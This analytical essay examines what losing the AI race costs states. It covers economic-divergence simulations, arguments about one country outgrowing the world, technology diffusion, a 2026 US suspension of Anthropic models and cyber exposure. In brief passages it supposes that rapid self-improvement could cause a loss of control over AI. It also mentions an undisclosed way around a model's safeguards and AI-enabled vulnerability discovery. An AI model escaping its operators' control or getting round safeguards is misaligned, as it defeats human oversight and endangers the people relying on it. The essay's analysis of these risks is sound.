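A modest change in spending can decide whether the gap widens or closes. In Sytsma's illustration of a stable gap, β is 0.2, μ is 0.05 and the λs are −0.15. The left side is then 0.010 and the right side 0.015, so the gap slowly closes. If the leader put twice as much of its extra income into hardware, the left side would be 0.020 and the right side 0.0075, so the gap would widen.

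Sytsma's range for the strength of reinvestment is meant to correspond to spending between 0.3 and 10 percent of national output a year on AI infrastructure. The bottom of the range is close to what the world spent on cloud computing in late 2025, and the top resembles a wartime mobilisation.

Neither loop requires the leader to have the best model. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a newsletter post in which Sytsma summarises his report, points out that China is good at building infrastructure and putting technology to use on a large scale, which might give it an economic advantage even if American models stayed ahead.

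### Results over twenty years

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random parameter values, each run covering 20 years. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. In about 51 percent of the runs, the leader's income per person reached a hundred times the follower's. In another 28 percent, the gap was widening, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 1.3 times as rich. In the remaining 21 percent, the forces that close gaps were stronger, and the economies converged.

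To go from equality to a hundredfold gap in 20 years, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. By comparison, according to Coefficient Giving's *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, Britain's income per person was roughly 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is roughly 25 times Mali's today.

Sytsma counts the runs with a 1.3-fold gap as decisive economic advantages because the gap is widening, but a follower with three quarters of the leader's income could still afford a substantial response. Only the runs with a hundredfold gap clearly fit his description of a follower that has run out of options. In those runs, a leader that put a tenth of its income into hardware each year would be spending ten times the follower's entire output.

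A longer head start made the gap larger but didn't make divergence more likely. As the head start increased from three months to two years, the share of runs with a hundredfold gap rose from 46 to 62 percent when investment was fast and from 39 to 58 percent when it was slow. The share that converged stayed between 20 and 24 percent in all cases. This is because the parameters in the equations determine whether a gap widens, while its starting size affects only how soon it becomes enormous. If the real economy worked like this and the loops were strong enough, being three months behind would eventually be as bad as being two years behind.

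Self-reinforcing technology was present in 96 percent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 82 runs, the reinvestment loop drove 80 and the development flywheel drove two. The median time to reach the gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it, though some of the faster runs took only three years, according to the newsletter post.

The flywheel's poor results are a little surprising, because in the middle of Sytsma's ranges for β, ρ and the negative λs, the loop is about seven times as strong as the forces against it. He partly attributes the results to the narrow conditions the flywheel needs, but his other explanation is more convincing. A leader that deploys more and more AI soon runs short of hardware, and from then on the gap depends on reinvestment. In the middle of the ranges, opposing forces almost exactly balance the reinvestment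 loop, so a run could easily go either way.

### When the follower acts late

For each run that reached a hundredfold gap, Sytsma also tested two policies the follower could adopt once the leader became five times as rich. Denial restricts the leader's advanced chips, supply chains and new infrastructure. Containment uses technical standards, purchasing rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of allied and third countries. The table shows the share of these runs in which each policy prevented a hundredfold gap within the 20 years.

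| Policy, starting at a fivefold gap | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3 percent | 30 percent |
| Medium denial | 6 percent | 68 percent |
| Strong denial | 12 percent | 93 percent |
| Weak containment | 0.3 percent | 10 percent |
| Strong containment | 0.8 percent | 19 percent |

When strong denial failed against self-reinforcing technology, it delayed the hundredfold gap by only 1.3 years on average. It worked more often if the follower started sooner, but still only about a quarter of the time.

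These failures are partly due to how Sytsma represents the policy. Strong denial lowers λ₁ by only 0.06, and in the runs with self-reinforcing technology λ₁ can be as high as 0.5, so in most of those runs the technology gap keeps reinforcing itself after the policy starts. A policy that did more damage to the leader's research would work better, but Sytsma's numbers don't show how much damage a real follower could do. Denial's success in the other runs is also less certain than it looks, because there were only about 80 of them.

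Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. But without self-reinforcing technology, strengthening denial raised its success rate from 30 to 93 percent with no change in timing, and strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starts. For a follower facing the reinvestment loop, a strong but somewhat late response may be better than a weak early one.

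Denial closely resembles the American chip controls on China, except that the lagging state imposes the controls on the leader. To do so, it would need leverage over the leader's supply chain, and the model doesn't include a source for that leverage. The lagging state's total output might help, because the model's gaps are per person. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so if America were five times as rich per person, its economy would be only about a quarter larger than China's.

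### What the percentages depend on

Half of the runs produced a hundredfold gap, but that share depends on the parameter ranges Sytsma chose, so it doesn't mean that such a gap has a 50 percent chance of happening. He used wide ranges because nobody knows the true values of many parameters, and he made every value within a range equally likely. The range for λ₁ was −0.30 to 0.50, and 62.5 percent of that range is above zero. Technology was therefore self-reinforcing in about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs, and every run with a positive λ₁ diverges.

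With his counts of hundredfold and converging runs, this is enough to work out roughly how the two groups fared:

| Outcome | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hundredfold gap within 20 years | 78 percent | 5 percent |
| Gap widening, but less than hundredfold | 22 percent | 38 percent |
| Gap closing | none | 56 percent |

Someone who accepted the rest of the model but gave self-reinforcing technology only a 10 percent chance would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13 percent. The simulations are much better evidence of what would follow from each assumption than of how likely any outcome is. Sytsma doesn't present them as forecasts, and he reports no test with a different range for λ₁.

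The top of that range comes from estimates of how much automation would speed up AI research. Sytsma supposes that software progress becomes four times as fast, that half of it matters to the wider economy, and that a quarter of the leader's gain survives copying. This gives 0.53, which he rounds down. But the calculation assumes that only the leader automates its research, and it then holds λ₁ constant for 20 years. A follower with a lag like China's today would probably automate its own research within a year or so. For the estimate to hold, the leader would have to keep most of its special advantage for the rest of the period, even though both had the technology.

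Sytsma acknowledges that a follower might also catch up faster as the gap grew, since there would be more to copy. In that case, a gap that would otherwise grow without limit would level off, though possibly at a very high level.

He did test several less important choices:

- Counting a fiftyfold gap instead of a hundredfold one adds about one percentage point to the share of runs that reach it.
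- Lowering capital's share of income from 30 to 10 percent changes the share of runs with a decisive economic advantage by less than one point.
- Allowing capital to wear out much more slowly or much faster makes no material difference.
- Changing the main parameters of his illustrative cases by 20 percent either way almost never changes which kind of outcome they lead to.

These results show that the outcome isn't due to the threshold or the ordinary economic numbers, but it could still be due to the assumptions about AI.

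One of those assumptions is that AI can replace human labour perfectly. In an appendix, Sytsma works out how the equations change if it can't. When AI supplies only a small part of an economy's labour, a lead in deployment affects income less, so the loops that run through deployment are weaker. They approach full strength as AI takes over most of the work. He concludes that imperfect replacement doesn't necessarily prevent a decisive economic advantage, but he doesn't rerun the simulations to see how often it would prevent one. A few jobs that only people could do might matter a great deal if the rest of the economy depended on them.

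Sytsma also assumes that AI reliably does what its operators want. That assumption is most doubtful in the runs where the leader gains most. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that rapid self-improvement makes a loss of control more likely, some of the runs that end with a hundredfold lead should instead end in disaster for the leader, and perhaps for the follower too.

*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates the United States and China, and its results differ considerably from those of Sytsma's model of an unnamed leader and follower. In the simulation, the United States keeps a stable lead in output as long as AI works as a tool that helps people. Once AI produces things independently, growth depends mostly on the number and capability of a country's AI agents, and China gains ground because both are rising quickly there. Sytsma makes a similar assumption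 about independent AI workers but usually finds that the leader pulls away. Each result depends heavily on the modeller's assumption about the follower's ability to add AI workers.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Sytsma's equations describe the gap between two economies but not how fast either is growing. Tom Davidson starts from growth in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), an essay whose conclusions he describes as tentative.

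As with AI capability, if one economy trails another by a constant number of years, the ratio between them stays the same while growth is steady and rises when growth accelerates. Davidson gives the example of a leader whose economy is 50 percent larger than the follower's. At today's growth of about 3 percent a year, the leader is 14 years ahead. If both economies follow the same path and eventually double every two years, the leader will still be 14 years ahead, but its economy will double seven times in that period. It will therefore be 128 times as large as the follower's and produce over 99 percent of their combined output.

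Growth could accelerate because AI would turn output into labour. A country can build a factory quickly, but it can't double its number of adult workers in a year. With AI, it could build more computers and robots to do the work, and their output would pay for still more of them. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) cites a historical precedent. World output has grown faster and faster over the past 10,000 years, when more output could support more people. But in the past 150 years, income per person in the leading countries has grown at a constant rate. One explanation is that people stopped having more children as they got richer, which broke a link between output and labour that AI might restore.

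Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much. Like the loop in AI research, this one has to overcome diminishing returns, which set in, for example, when the best sites for power plants are taken.

Davidson's figures make it possible to apply the argument to the United States and China. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output and China about 20 percent, so the American economy is 1.25 times as large. At 3 percent growth, that is a lead of seven and a half years. If both economies later doubled every two years, the same lead in time would make the American economy about 14 times as large. This calculation assumes that China would follow the same path at the same pace, but for decades China has grown much faster than the United States by adopting existing technology.

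For a lead in AI alone to produce economic dominance, output would have to grow very quickly. Suppose two economies are the same size and one starts accelerating six months before the other. If output doubles every year, the leader becomes 1.4 times as large as the other. To become 64 times as large, its output would have to double every month. Davidson thinks output could eventually double in weeks, but estimates that machines, buildings and other physical capital would take about a year to double just after AGI. So at first, the size of the economy would matter more than a six-month lead in AI.

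### Trade and the need for a majority

The United States wouldn't outgrow the rest of the world just by being the largest economy. As Davidson notes, the other countries could trade with one another and grow as one economy. They produce 75 percent of world output, so they would outgrow the United States if all had the same AI. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. With a majority, it could refuse any trade deal that would let the others keep up.

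An AI lead might give a state most of the world's output. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1 to 8 percent. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce about 72 percent of the world's output. The same growth would give China two thirds. This is a loose comparison, because Britain took four centuries and started so small that it never came near a majority. A country that already produces a quarter of the world's output also has far fewer foreign customers and suppliers at whose expense it can grow.

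The United States could also form a bloc. Together with the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia, it already produces slightly more than half of world output. But some members of the bloc might later outgrow the others. Davidson imagines 100 equally rich people, of whom 51 form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to their partners. He thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments could prevent this among countries. A small ally with no frontier developer would still rely on the promises of a partner that no longer needed it.

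Cutting off trade would be expensive at first, since no country makes everything it needs. For example, the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about making the machines that print advanced chips. Davidson thinks a leader might accept that loss. If a break cut output to a third everywhere, a country that had produced most of the world's output would still produce most of it, and during very fast growth it could recover quickly. It could also reduce its dependence on trade gradually and keep growing while it did so.

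### Why the leader might sell its advantage

Davidson takes diffusion more seriously than the other objections. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, which is how Japan and China grew so much faster than the United States for parts of the last century. The leader could try to stop the copying, but its own companies would have strong reasons to help the followers.

Advanced AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are outside the United States. In Davidson's example, American AI shows workers in Germany how to use their existing machines to build better robots, which then build more robots there. If several American companies offer similar AI, competition lowers the price and the German companies may keep most of the gains. An AI company with no competitors could keep more, but the factories would still be in Germany.

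Each sale would make the American seller and the German buyer richer. It would also teach people outside the United States how to use and eventually make the technology, which would lower America's future share of world output. The seller has no reason to care about that loss, so the American government would have to ban many profitable sales to prevent it. The United States would give up income in the short term and might lose the business to Chinese AI companies.

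Davidson therefore concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend today's chip controls so that they outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power with the help of obedient AI might also try to outgrow the world. Otherwise, he expects many Americans to object to making themselves and other democracies poorer for the sake of dominance.

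The cost of losing therefore depends on what the leader wants. If the leader sells freely, a follower may become much richer than it is today while remaining somewhat behind. If the leader restricts sales, the same lag could ruin the follower. The first possibility offers little reassurance to a follower that expects to face restrictions.

### How hard the leader would have to try

Kokotajlo, in his exchange with Davidson, thought it would take much less effort. He thought even a small country, such as Israel, could outgrow the rest of the world with a head start of years, or perhaps only months, if nobody attacked or blockaded it, because followers with worse AI would copy too slowly to keep up.

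He agreed with Davidson that the leader's companies would sell and manufacture abroad, but didn't think this would save the other countries. European colonisers built mines, railways and plantations in Africa, America and India, often through trade, and the profits still went mostly to Europe. The leader would sell its second-best AI and keep the best for itself, so other countries could be unable to buy the technology they needed to compete even if they had plenty of money.

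Davidson replied that governments could tax what companies produced on their territory. Companies with rare skills could also bargain. ASML, for example, could refuse a bad offer from the leader, wait six months and work with the follower instead. Kokotajlo expected a superintelligent AI to get around such a company by buying it, hiring away its staff or going to its suppliers. Davidson thought that going to the suppliers would take the leader many months, which might be its entire lead.

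Much of the disagreement was about how fast the physical economy could grow. Davidson expects AI software to eventually improve more slowly. After that, a follower six months behind would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If building the new robots and factories took many more years, the follower could take part in most of that growth. To outgrow everyone else, the leader would need more than half of the world's useful physical capital before the follower's AI caught up.

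According to Davidson's essay, the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. If the leading country starts with a quarter of it and the rest of the world's capital doesn't grow, the leader has to triple its capital from $100 trillion to $300 trillion to match the rest of the world combined. To do that in six months, its capital would have to double about every four months. At Davidson's estimate of one doubling a year, it would reach only $141 trillion in that time.

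A company would need far more. Davidson supposes that one buys $1 trillion of capital and has nine months before anyone matches its AI. It would overtake the rest of the world only if its capital doubled every month, reaching $512 trillion. He thinks this probably wouldn't happen but calls it strikingly plausible. He later added that it was more plausible than he had first thought, because the nine months should start after AI's fastest period of improvement, when AI would be better at designing robots.

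Davidson accepted that a leader could outgrow the rest of the world if it reached a majority of physical capital in time, but he doubted that factories and robots would multiply that fast. Kokotajlo thought they might. He gave superintelligent AI a more than 5 percent chance of building something as radical as self-copying nanotechnology within three months, though he also called his view of industrial growth an extremely unconfident guess. Neither cited evidence of a factory, or a group of factories, reproducing itself in a few months. Evidence that AI speeds up AI research doesn't settle this, because industrial growth also requires physical work, such as pouring concrete and mining copper, that better software can't do by itself.

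Kokotajlo withdrew part of the Israeli example too. He thought the United States would catch up quickly if it were six months behind but had more than ten times as much computing power. In the present race, the leader has both the better models and most of the chips, so China would have no computing advantage with which to catch up. It would, however, have a very large manufacturing industry in which to use AI.

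### Making a temporary lead permanent

Growth can't accelerate forever. Followers start to catch up when the leader approaches the limits of what technology can do, so even a lead of 90 percent of world output might last only until then. Davidson's second argument is that the leader could use that time to claim resources nobody owns yet.

Most resources are in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that collected much of the rest could have an economy vastly larger than any on Earth. If countries claimed the solar system's resources in proportion to their output, a country that produced 90 percent of world output at the time would get 90 percent of them. The leader's share wouldn't grow, but followers could no longer catch up just by learning to use the same technology.

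The leader's share would grow further if reaching space first let it claim nearly all the resources there. Davidson considers this plausible but doesn't try to settle the question. A country with 60 percent of world output might have trouble keeping other countries out of space, since they would understand what they were about to lose. The leader could promise to respect their sovereignty on Earth, but this would help only if they had a reason to believe the promise.

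Davidson deliberately leaves war out of his essay. Winter-Levy objected that no amount of growth would give the leader complete domination as long as a rival could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Davidson admitted that he should have addressed this, but replied that an economy that large would eventually develop the technology to remove the threat. Followers would still have time to respond before then, because they would see the leader's economy pulling ahead and its industry moving into space while their own nuclear weapons still worked.

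## What second place costs a state that survives it

If the leader conquers nobody and every follower eventually gets the technology, a follower loses only time. How much that delay hurts the follower depends on how fast the leader's economy grows in the meantime.

Suppose two countries are alike except that one adopts AI five years after the other. If income in the leading country grows 2 percent a year, that country is about 10 percent richer than the other. If AI has raised its growth to 30 percent a year, it is 3.7 times as rich. The table shows this ratio for other delays and growth rates.

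| Delay | 2 percent growth | 18 percent growth | 30 percent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| six months | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.14 |
| five years | 1.10 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| ten years | 1.22 | 5.2 | 13.8 |

China's models are roughly six months behind America's. If its economy were also only six months late in using AI, the delay would cost it about 12 percent of its income, even at 30 percent annual growth. The loss would be larger if the gap made itself wider, as it does in many of Sytsma's simulations.

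Most countries would wait longer for the technology than the state in second place. Coefficient Giving's essay on catch-up growth models what AI would do to the low- and middle-income countries outside China, which have 5.4 billion people between them. As a warning, it cites Mali, which has fallen much further behind Britain since 1800 even though it eventually got much of the technology of the Industrial Revolution.

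In the essay's central scenario, machines take over the tasks of the frontier economies within 15 years, and growth there rises to 18 percent a year. The poorer countries go through the same process ten years later. At the end, their average income is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay, roughly the effect of missing ten years of 18 percent growth.

People in Benin can already use ChatGPT on their phones, but the ten-year delay is in automating production, which pays sooner where wages are high. Suppose a robot that replaces one worker costs $50,000 a year. In Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000, an employer would save $15,000 by using the robot. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, where the worker costs $2,000, the employer would lose $48,000.

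In this model, the delay *D* depends on how long machine costs take to halve, *H*, and on how many times worse the ratio of machine costs to wages is in the poorer country, *c*:

*D* = *H* × log₂ *c*

If machine costs halve every three years, a ratio ten times worse means a delay of about ten years. If the robot costs the same in both cities, the ratio is 32.5 times worse in Lilongwe than in Seattle, so the delay is about 15 years.

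It makes sense for an employer in Lilongwe to turn down a $50,000 robot, but the city has a problem if robots elsewhere start making goods for less than its workers can. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of the essay, pointed out that the few countries that did catch up began by selling goods that cheap labour could make, then reinvested the earnings. Automation could stop other countries from doing the same. A country that automates late might then become poorer than it is now, whereas the table shows only a delay in its growth.

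The essay values each year of faster adoption at $42.6 trillion in present income, or about $7,900 per person, which is nearly two years of average income in these countries. But the estimate assumes that robots can do most physical work and that full automation brings 18 percent growth. Most mainstream economists expect AI to add between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. If it added one point, a ten-year delay would leave a country about 10 percent poorer than it could have been.

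### Technology that arrives but hardly spreads

The model also assumes that the late countries eventually automate as fully as the early ones, but earlier technologies often didn't spread that far. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) covers 25 technologies, from cotton spindles to the internet, in 139 countries, and measures separately how long each took to arrive and how heavily people then used it.

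They did this by comparing curves of how a technology spread through each country. Once they allowed for income, the curves had much the same shape everywhere. A curve lies further to the right if the technology came later, and levels off lower if people in that country use it less.

In Comin and Mestieri's sample, technologies reached countries an average of 42 years after their invention. The delay fell from 130 years for spindles to six years for the internet. Western countries, which here include Japan, got new technologies sooner than the rest, but their advantage shrank. According to the estimated trends, other countries adopted a technology invented in 1820 about 42 years after Western ones did, but were only about three years behind for one invented in 1983.

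The gap in how intensively countries used new technologies, by contrast, widened. By the same kind of estimate, non-Western countries used a technology from 1820 about 55 percent as intensively as Western countries did, and one from 1983 only about 24 percent as intensively. Individual technologies vary widely around this trend, but the gap widened in every alternative calculation that Comin and Mestieri tried.

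Western countries were 1.9 times as rich as the others in 1820 and 7.2 times as rich in 2000. Comin and Mestieri estimate that differences in the spread of technology account for three quarters of the increase. Much of the effect in the nineteenth century came from technologies reaching the other countries late, and in the twentieth from those countries using them less intensively.

Given this history, the release date of an open-weight model is a poor measure of how far behind most countries are. Mobile phones and the internet reached developing countries only a few years after rich ones, as Comin (2016) notes. An open-weight model can be downloaded the day it is released, but a textile factory or a tax office may still make little use of it. An IMF paper cited in Coefficient Giving's essay finds, based on activity on Windows devices, that people in poor countries already use language models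 less than people in rich ones.

Comin and Mestieri don't try to explain why use diverged, but they mention bad roads, scarce credit and interest groups that keep a technology out as possible obstacles. AI doesn't need roads, so it could escape some of what held back older technologies, but it does need electricity, and a company without credit can't buy robots.

### Ding's case that adoption matters more than invention

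In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, his testimony to the US Senate's intelligence committee, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2023) drew a similar distinction between a great power's capacity to invent new technologies and its capacity to spread them through its economy. He argued that the capacity to spread them is often the better guide to long-term growth. The Soviet Union invented a lot after the Second World War, and observers who counted its inventions overestimated it.

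Ding's later book develops the argument with cases from Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan, according to Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025). Electricity is one of his examples. Masoud (2026), in *Diffuse and Democratize*, writes that the dynamo did little for American productivity until decades later, when factories had reorganised and workers had learned new skills. To keep its lead in steam power, Britain tried to stop skilled engineers from emigrating, but they left anyway.

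If AI is like electricity, a state that comes second in inventing it may lose very little. Ding cites an estimate that 93 percent of productivity growth in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, came from knowledge that originated abroad. This is encouraging for countries like Germany and Japan, which have engineers, credit and reliable power, but much less so for Mali, because the estimate covers countries that were already good at absorbing technology.

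Ding also thought that China was much worse at spreading technology than at inventing it. He split the measures in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into invention and adoption, and averaged each country's world rankings in each group. China's average rank for invention was 13.8, close to the US average of 11.9, but for adoption it was 47.2, compared with 26.9 for the US. He also found that Chinese businesses were slow to use cloud computing and industrial robots.

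Ding told the senators that China trailed by years in large language models, but it now trails by months. His finding about robots also fits poorly with China's 54 percent share of the world's robot installations, which The Cipher Brief's contributor cited. But if China has become good at adopting technology, Ding's theory implies that it could lead in economic growth even with the second-best models.

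In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), Ding describes the AI race as a marathon to spread the technology rather than a sprint to AGI. But AGI might do much of the slow work of spreading it. Electric motors took about forty years to become dominant in American factories, largely because people had to work out how to reorganise production around them. An AI that can do practically all intellectual work could redesign the factory, write its software and train the staff. A company in Nigeria that can't find chemical engineers might run a plant with an AI's help.

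Coefficient Giving's essay presents the chemical plant as a reason for hope, but one that probably doesn't outweigh expensive machines, unreliable electricity and high interest rates. That seems right for the next few years, because a company can learn from AGI exactly what to build and still lack the money to build it. The case for hope is stronger in offices, where most of the change is in software and habits.

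Coming second would also do more harm if adoption were quick. Getting the invention six months early makes little difference if every country needs forty years to reorganise its factories, but it shows up in output almost immediately if reorganising takes a year. So Ding's argument is most reassuring to a follower when AI changes the economy slowly, which is also when there is less to fear from losing.

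Ding limits the argument to economic growth. He told the senators that it applies less to military power and control over supply chains, where being first may matter more.

### Paying for access and losing it

A state without its own frontier developer can rent foreign AI. The payments are part of the cost of losing the race, but they needn't be ruinous. If foreign AI raises a country's output by 10 percent and the suppliers charge 2 percent of output, the country still gains 8 percent. It would keep much less if a single supplier could charge nearly everything the AI was worth, but American companies currently compete with one another and with open-weight models.

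The supplier, or the supplier's government, can also cut off access. The United States did so in June 2026.

In April, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding security flaws. Instead, Anthropic gave it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could fix their systems first. The Decoder reported that the core group consisted of 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and that about 40 other organisations also took part. European authorities had almost no access to the model, though Britain was already running its own tests.

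Governments without access to Anthropic's Mythos model tried to get it. In May, Schaefer reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (2026) that European banks, software companies and governments still couldn't test their defences against Mythos. On 1 June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026), Anthropic was about to admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to its access programme. Australia's security agencies got access at about the same time, and India had joined a few weeks earlier.

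On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a public version with its hacking abilities restricted. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but the government's letter gave no details.

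The order made no exception for allies, so an Australian official protecting a power grid counted as a foreign national, just as a Chinese hacker did. Greenberg Traurig (2026), a law firm, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed to check users' nationality.

Anthropic let some organisations keep the older Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reported that American security firms kept it while a European agency did not, and that it was unclear how Anthropic was choosing. Techzine reported that ENISA, which had been expecting to join, learned that access was no longer possible. European access to one of the most capable security tools therefore depended first on the US government and then on a private company's judgement.

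The government lifted the order on 1 July, 19 days after issuing it. Atlantic Council's *When the plug gets pulled* points out that few institutions had come to depend on the models, because Fable 5 had been public for barely a week. The immediate damage was therefore small, but *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI* (Das and Aryan, 2026) quotes Neehar Pathare, who runs an Indian cybersecurity company, as saying that without Mythos, Indian companies would again need weeks to fix flaws they could have fixed in hours. Pathare sells security services, so he has some reason to exaggerate the danger.

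An order like this would do far more harm in five years if hospitals, banks and ministries had by then built their work around one supplier's model. The threat of one would also be much more useful. A government that wanted a trade concession could hint at a suspension without ordering one.

Even a government on good terms with Washington could lose access because of a dispute between others. Shortly before the order, Anthropic had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk. The Atlantic Council doesn't claim that this dispute caused the suspension, but African governments were not involved in the dispute and learned of the suspension from the news.

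Governments that had lost access could do little immediately except ask for it back. An Indian official told Das and Aryan that India would raise the matter through diplomatic channels. In Britain's House of Lords, a member asked whether the country's dependence on American companies had become a danger to national security. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports that the minister didn't answer directly, but said Britain should build "technologies that no one else can do without". ACS's *Australia loses access to Anthropic's most advanced AI* reports that the head of Australia's national computing society called for stronger AI skills and capability at home. Several governments have longer-term programmes with that aim.

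The British minister's answer makes more sense than it may seem. A state that makes something the leader needs can threaten to withhold it in return. The Netherlands, for example, has ASML's chip-making machines, and China processes most of the world's rare earths, but most states have nothing comparable.

The leader's power to cut off access may not last. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, and American companies sold deliberately weakened products abroad. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) explains that the policy failed once anyone could get strong encryption for free, because the restrictions then hurt American companies without protecting anybody. Open-weight models could undermine restrictions on AI in the same way.

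But encryption software ran on ordinary computers, and once people had a copy, no company could disable it. The most capable AI models run in their developers' data centres, which makes them easy to switch off, and copying one wouldn't help a country with nowhere to run it. In the encryption dispute, the EU also secured looser rules for its members first, and African states benefited only later.

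The June order had little effect on China, which has its own frontier developers and depends on other countries mainly for chips. In research that Ding described in 2023, he and a colleague found 17 Chinese language models trained on chips from the American company Nvidia and only three trained on Chinese ones. That dependence slows China's progress, but no foreign government can switch off the models China already has. A state that rents its AI from abroad could lose access to all of it in an evening.

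### Open to attack while waiting

ACS reports that, according to Anthropic, the AI model Mythos found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Attackers can exploit the same flaws that Mythos finds for defenders, so a state that waits for such a model may be harmed before it can use one.

In AISI's hacking tests, which included attacks on undefended networks, the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier. This delay matters because attackers may get the capability before defenders do. Suppose American developers build a model with a given level of hacking skill in January, and a hostile government steals it or builds its own by April. A foreign hospital gets an equally good open-weight model in July and needs a month to find and fix the flaws in its software. The hospital is exposed from April to August. With access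 in January, it would have finished in February, two months before the hostile government could attack.

Defenders are slower than attackers even when both get a model on the same day. A hospital has to find money for security fixes, test each one and avoid shutting down equipment that patients depend on, while a criminal with an open-weight model can act without anyone's approval. Getting models sooner therefore helps a country only if its defenders can act quickly once they have them.

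The leader's head start partly protects other countries. If Microsoft or Apple uses Mythos to find a flaw and sends out a fix, a bank in Brazil gets it along with everyone else. But those companies won't repair software the bank wrote for itself, or the system a government built to run its pensions. This is why it mattered that European banks and governments couldn't run the tests themselves.

Attackers can also use a published fix to find the flaw it repairs, which is how GLM-5.3 could turn Mozilla's fixes into working attacks on Firefox. So countries where people update their computers slowly could become less safe when the leader starts finding and fixing flaws faster.

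China is exposed mainly to attacks from the United States and can respond in kind. It can also search its networks for weaknesses with its own models, although they may miss flaws that a better American model would find. A state with no frontier developer may face attacks from either power and from criminals using open models, and it has to borrow the tools for its defence. Britain has done better than most such states because it has an institute that can test new models early. Testing gives it warning of what is coming, but not the freedom to use a model on every hospital network in the country.

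### The case that most states can manage

In *The Great AI Game*, Johannes Späth (2026) of the Austrian Institute for International Affairs argues that the United States and China are in a race where second place brings losses that compound. He thinks most governments are wrong to worry about that race, because every other state is instead deciding whom to depend on and how much. These states can adapt open-weight models for most of what they want to do, including factory automation, public administration and military logistics, without training a frontier model of their own.

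Recent wars provide some evidence that a state without a leading AI developer can still put AI to military use. Ukraine has no frontier developer, but it has more than 200 companies making AI-powered drones, some of which can lock onto a target and hit it after jamming has cut off the pilot. In April 2026 its army captured a Russian position using only unmanned machines, which Späth says had never happened before. Israel, which also has no leading developer of general-purpose models, used its own AI systems to produce about 100 bombing targets a day in Gaza, up from about 50 a year.

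His example from the American war with Iran supports his case less well. In February 2026 the Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude with software from Palantir to help choose more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. An open-weight model might have done that job too, but he gives no evidence that one has. The system also needed a lot of computing power, processing about 20 billion tokens a day at its busiest. A government with a good model but few chips couldn't have worked on that scale.

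Whether a model is sufficient also depends on what a state uses it for. An open model that can process tax returns accurately this year will still be able to do so after frontier models improve. A ministry that uses it loses some efficiency, but it has no adversary to keep up with. A model that guides air defences has to be good enough against whatever the enemy has, so it can become insufficient when the enemy's capabilities improve. Späth lists both kinds of use, but his argument is much more convincing for administrative work than for defence.

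He accepts that the situation may not last. If American developers found a way to prevent distillation, open models might fall behind, and countries that had planned around them would be stuck. He also expects more capable models to cost more to run, which would favour states with large data centres even if everyone could download the same weights. Masoud similarly argues that smaller states can adopt AI quickly if followers can easily copy frontier models, but become dependent if chips and data centres remain scarce. She cites an estimate that about 30 countries have most of the world's advanced computing power for AI.

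Späth gives less support for his claim about the two leaders. He says that being second compounds into a disadvantage, but not how large the disadvantage would become or why China couldn't recover from it. He also stresses that distillation weakens the American lead. China benefits most directly from this, so the reassurance he offers other states partly applies to China too.

For most of the other states, the most likely enemy is a neighbour that can download the same models, so neither side loses much by being six months behind the United States. That could change quickly if only one of them had an ally willing to share its frontier model.

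## When a state that is behind keeps racing and when it stops

A state that is behind in AI can keep paying to compete at the frontier, or it can stop and use what others build. Most states never had the first option, so the choice matters mainly for the runner-up. The runner-up may compete harder if second place would be worse, but if it expects to lose whatever it does, it may stop to save money.

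A contestant that expects to lose tries less hard or quits, which economists call the discouragement effect. Suppose winning is worth 100 to a state and competing costs 20. With an even chance of winning, competing brings in 50 on average, a net gain of 30. With a 10 percent chance, it brings in 10, a net loss of 10, so the state should quit. A leader that sees its rival give up can relax too, which is why lopsided contests are often less intense than close ones.

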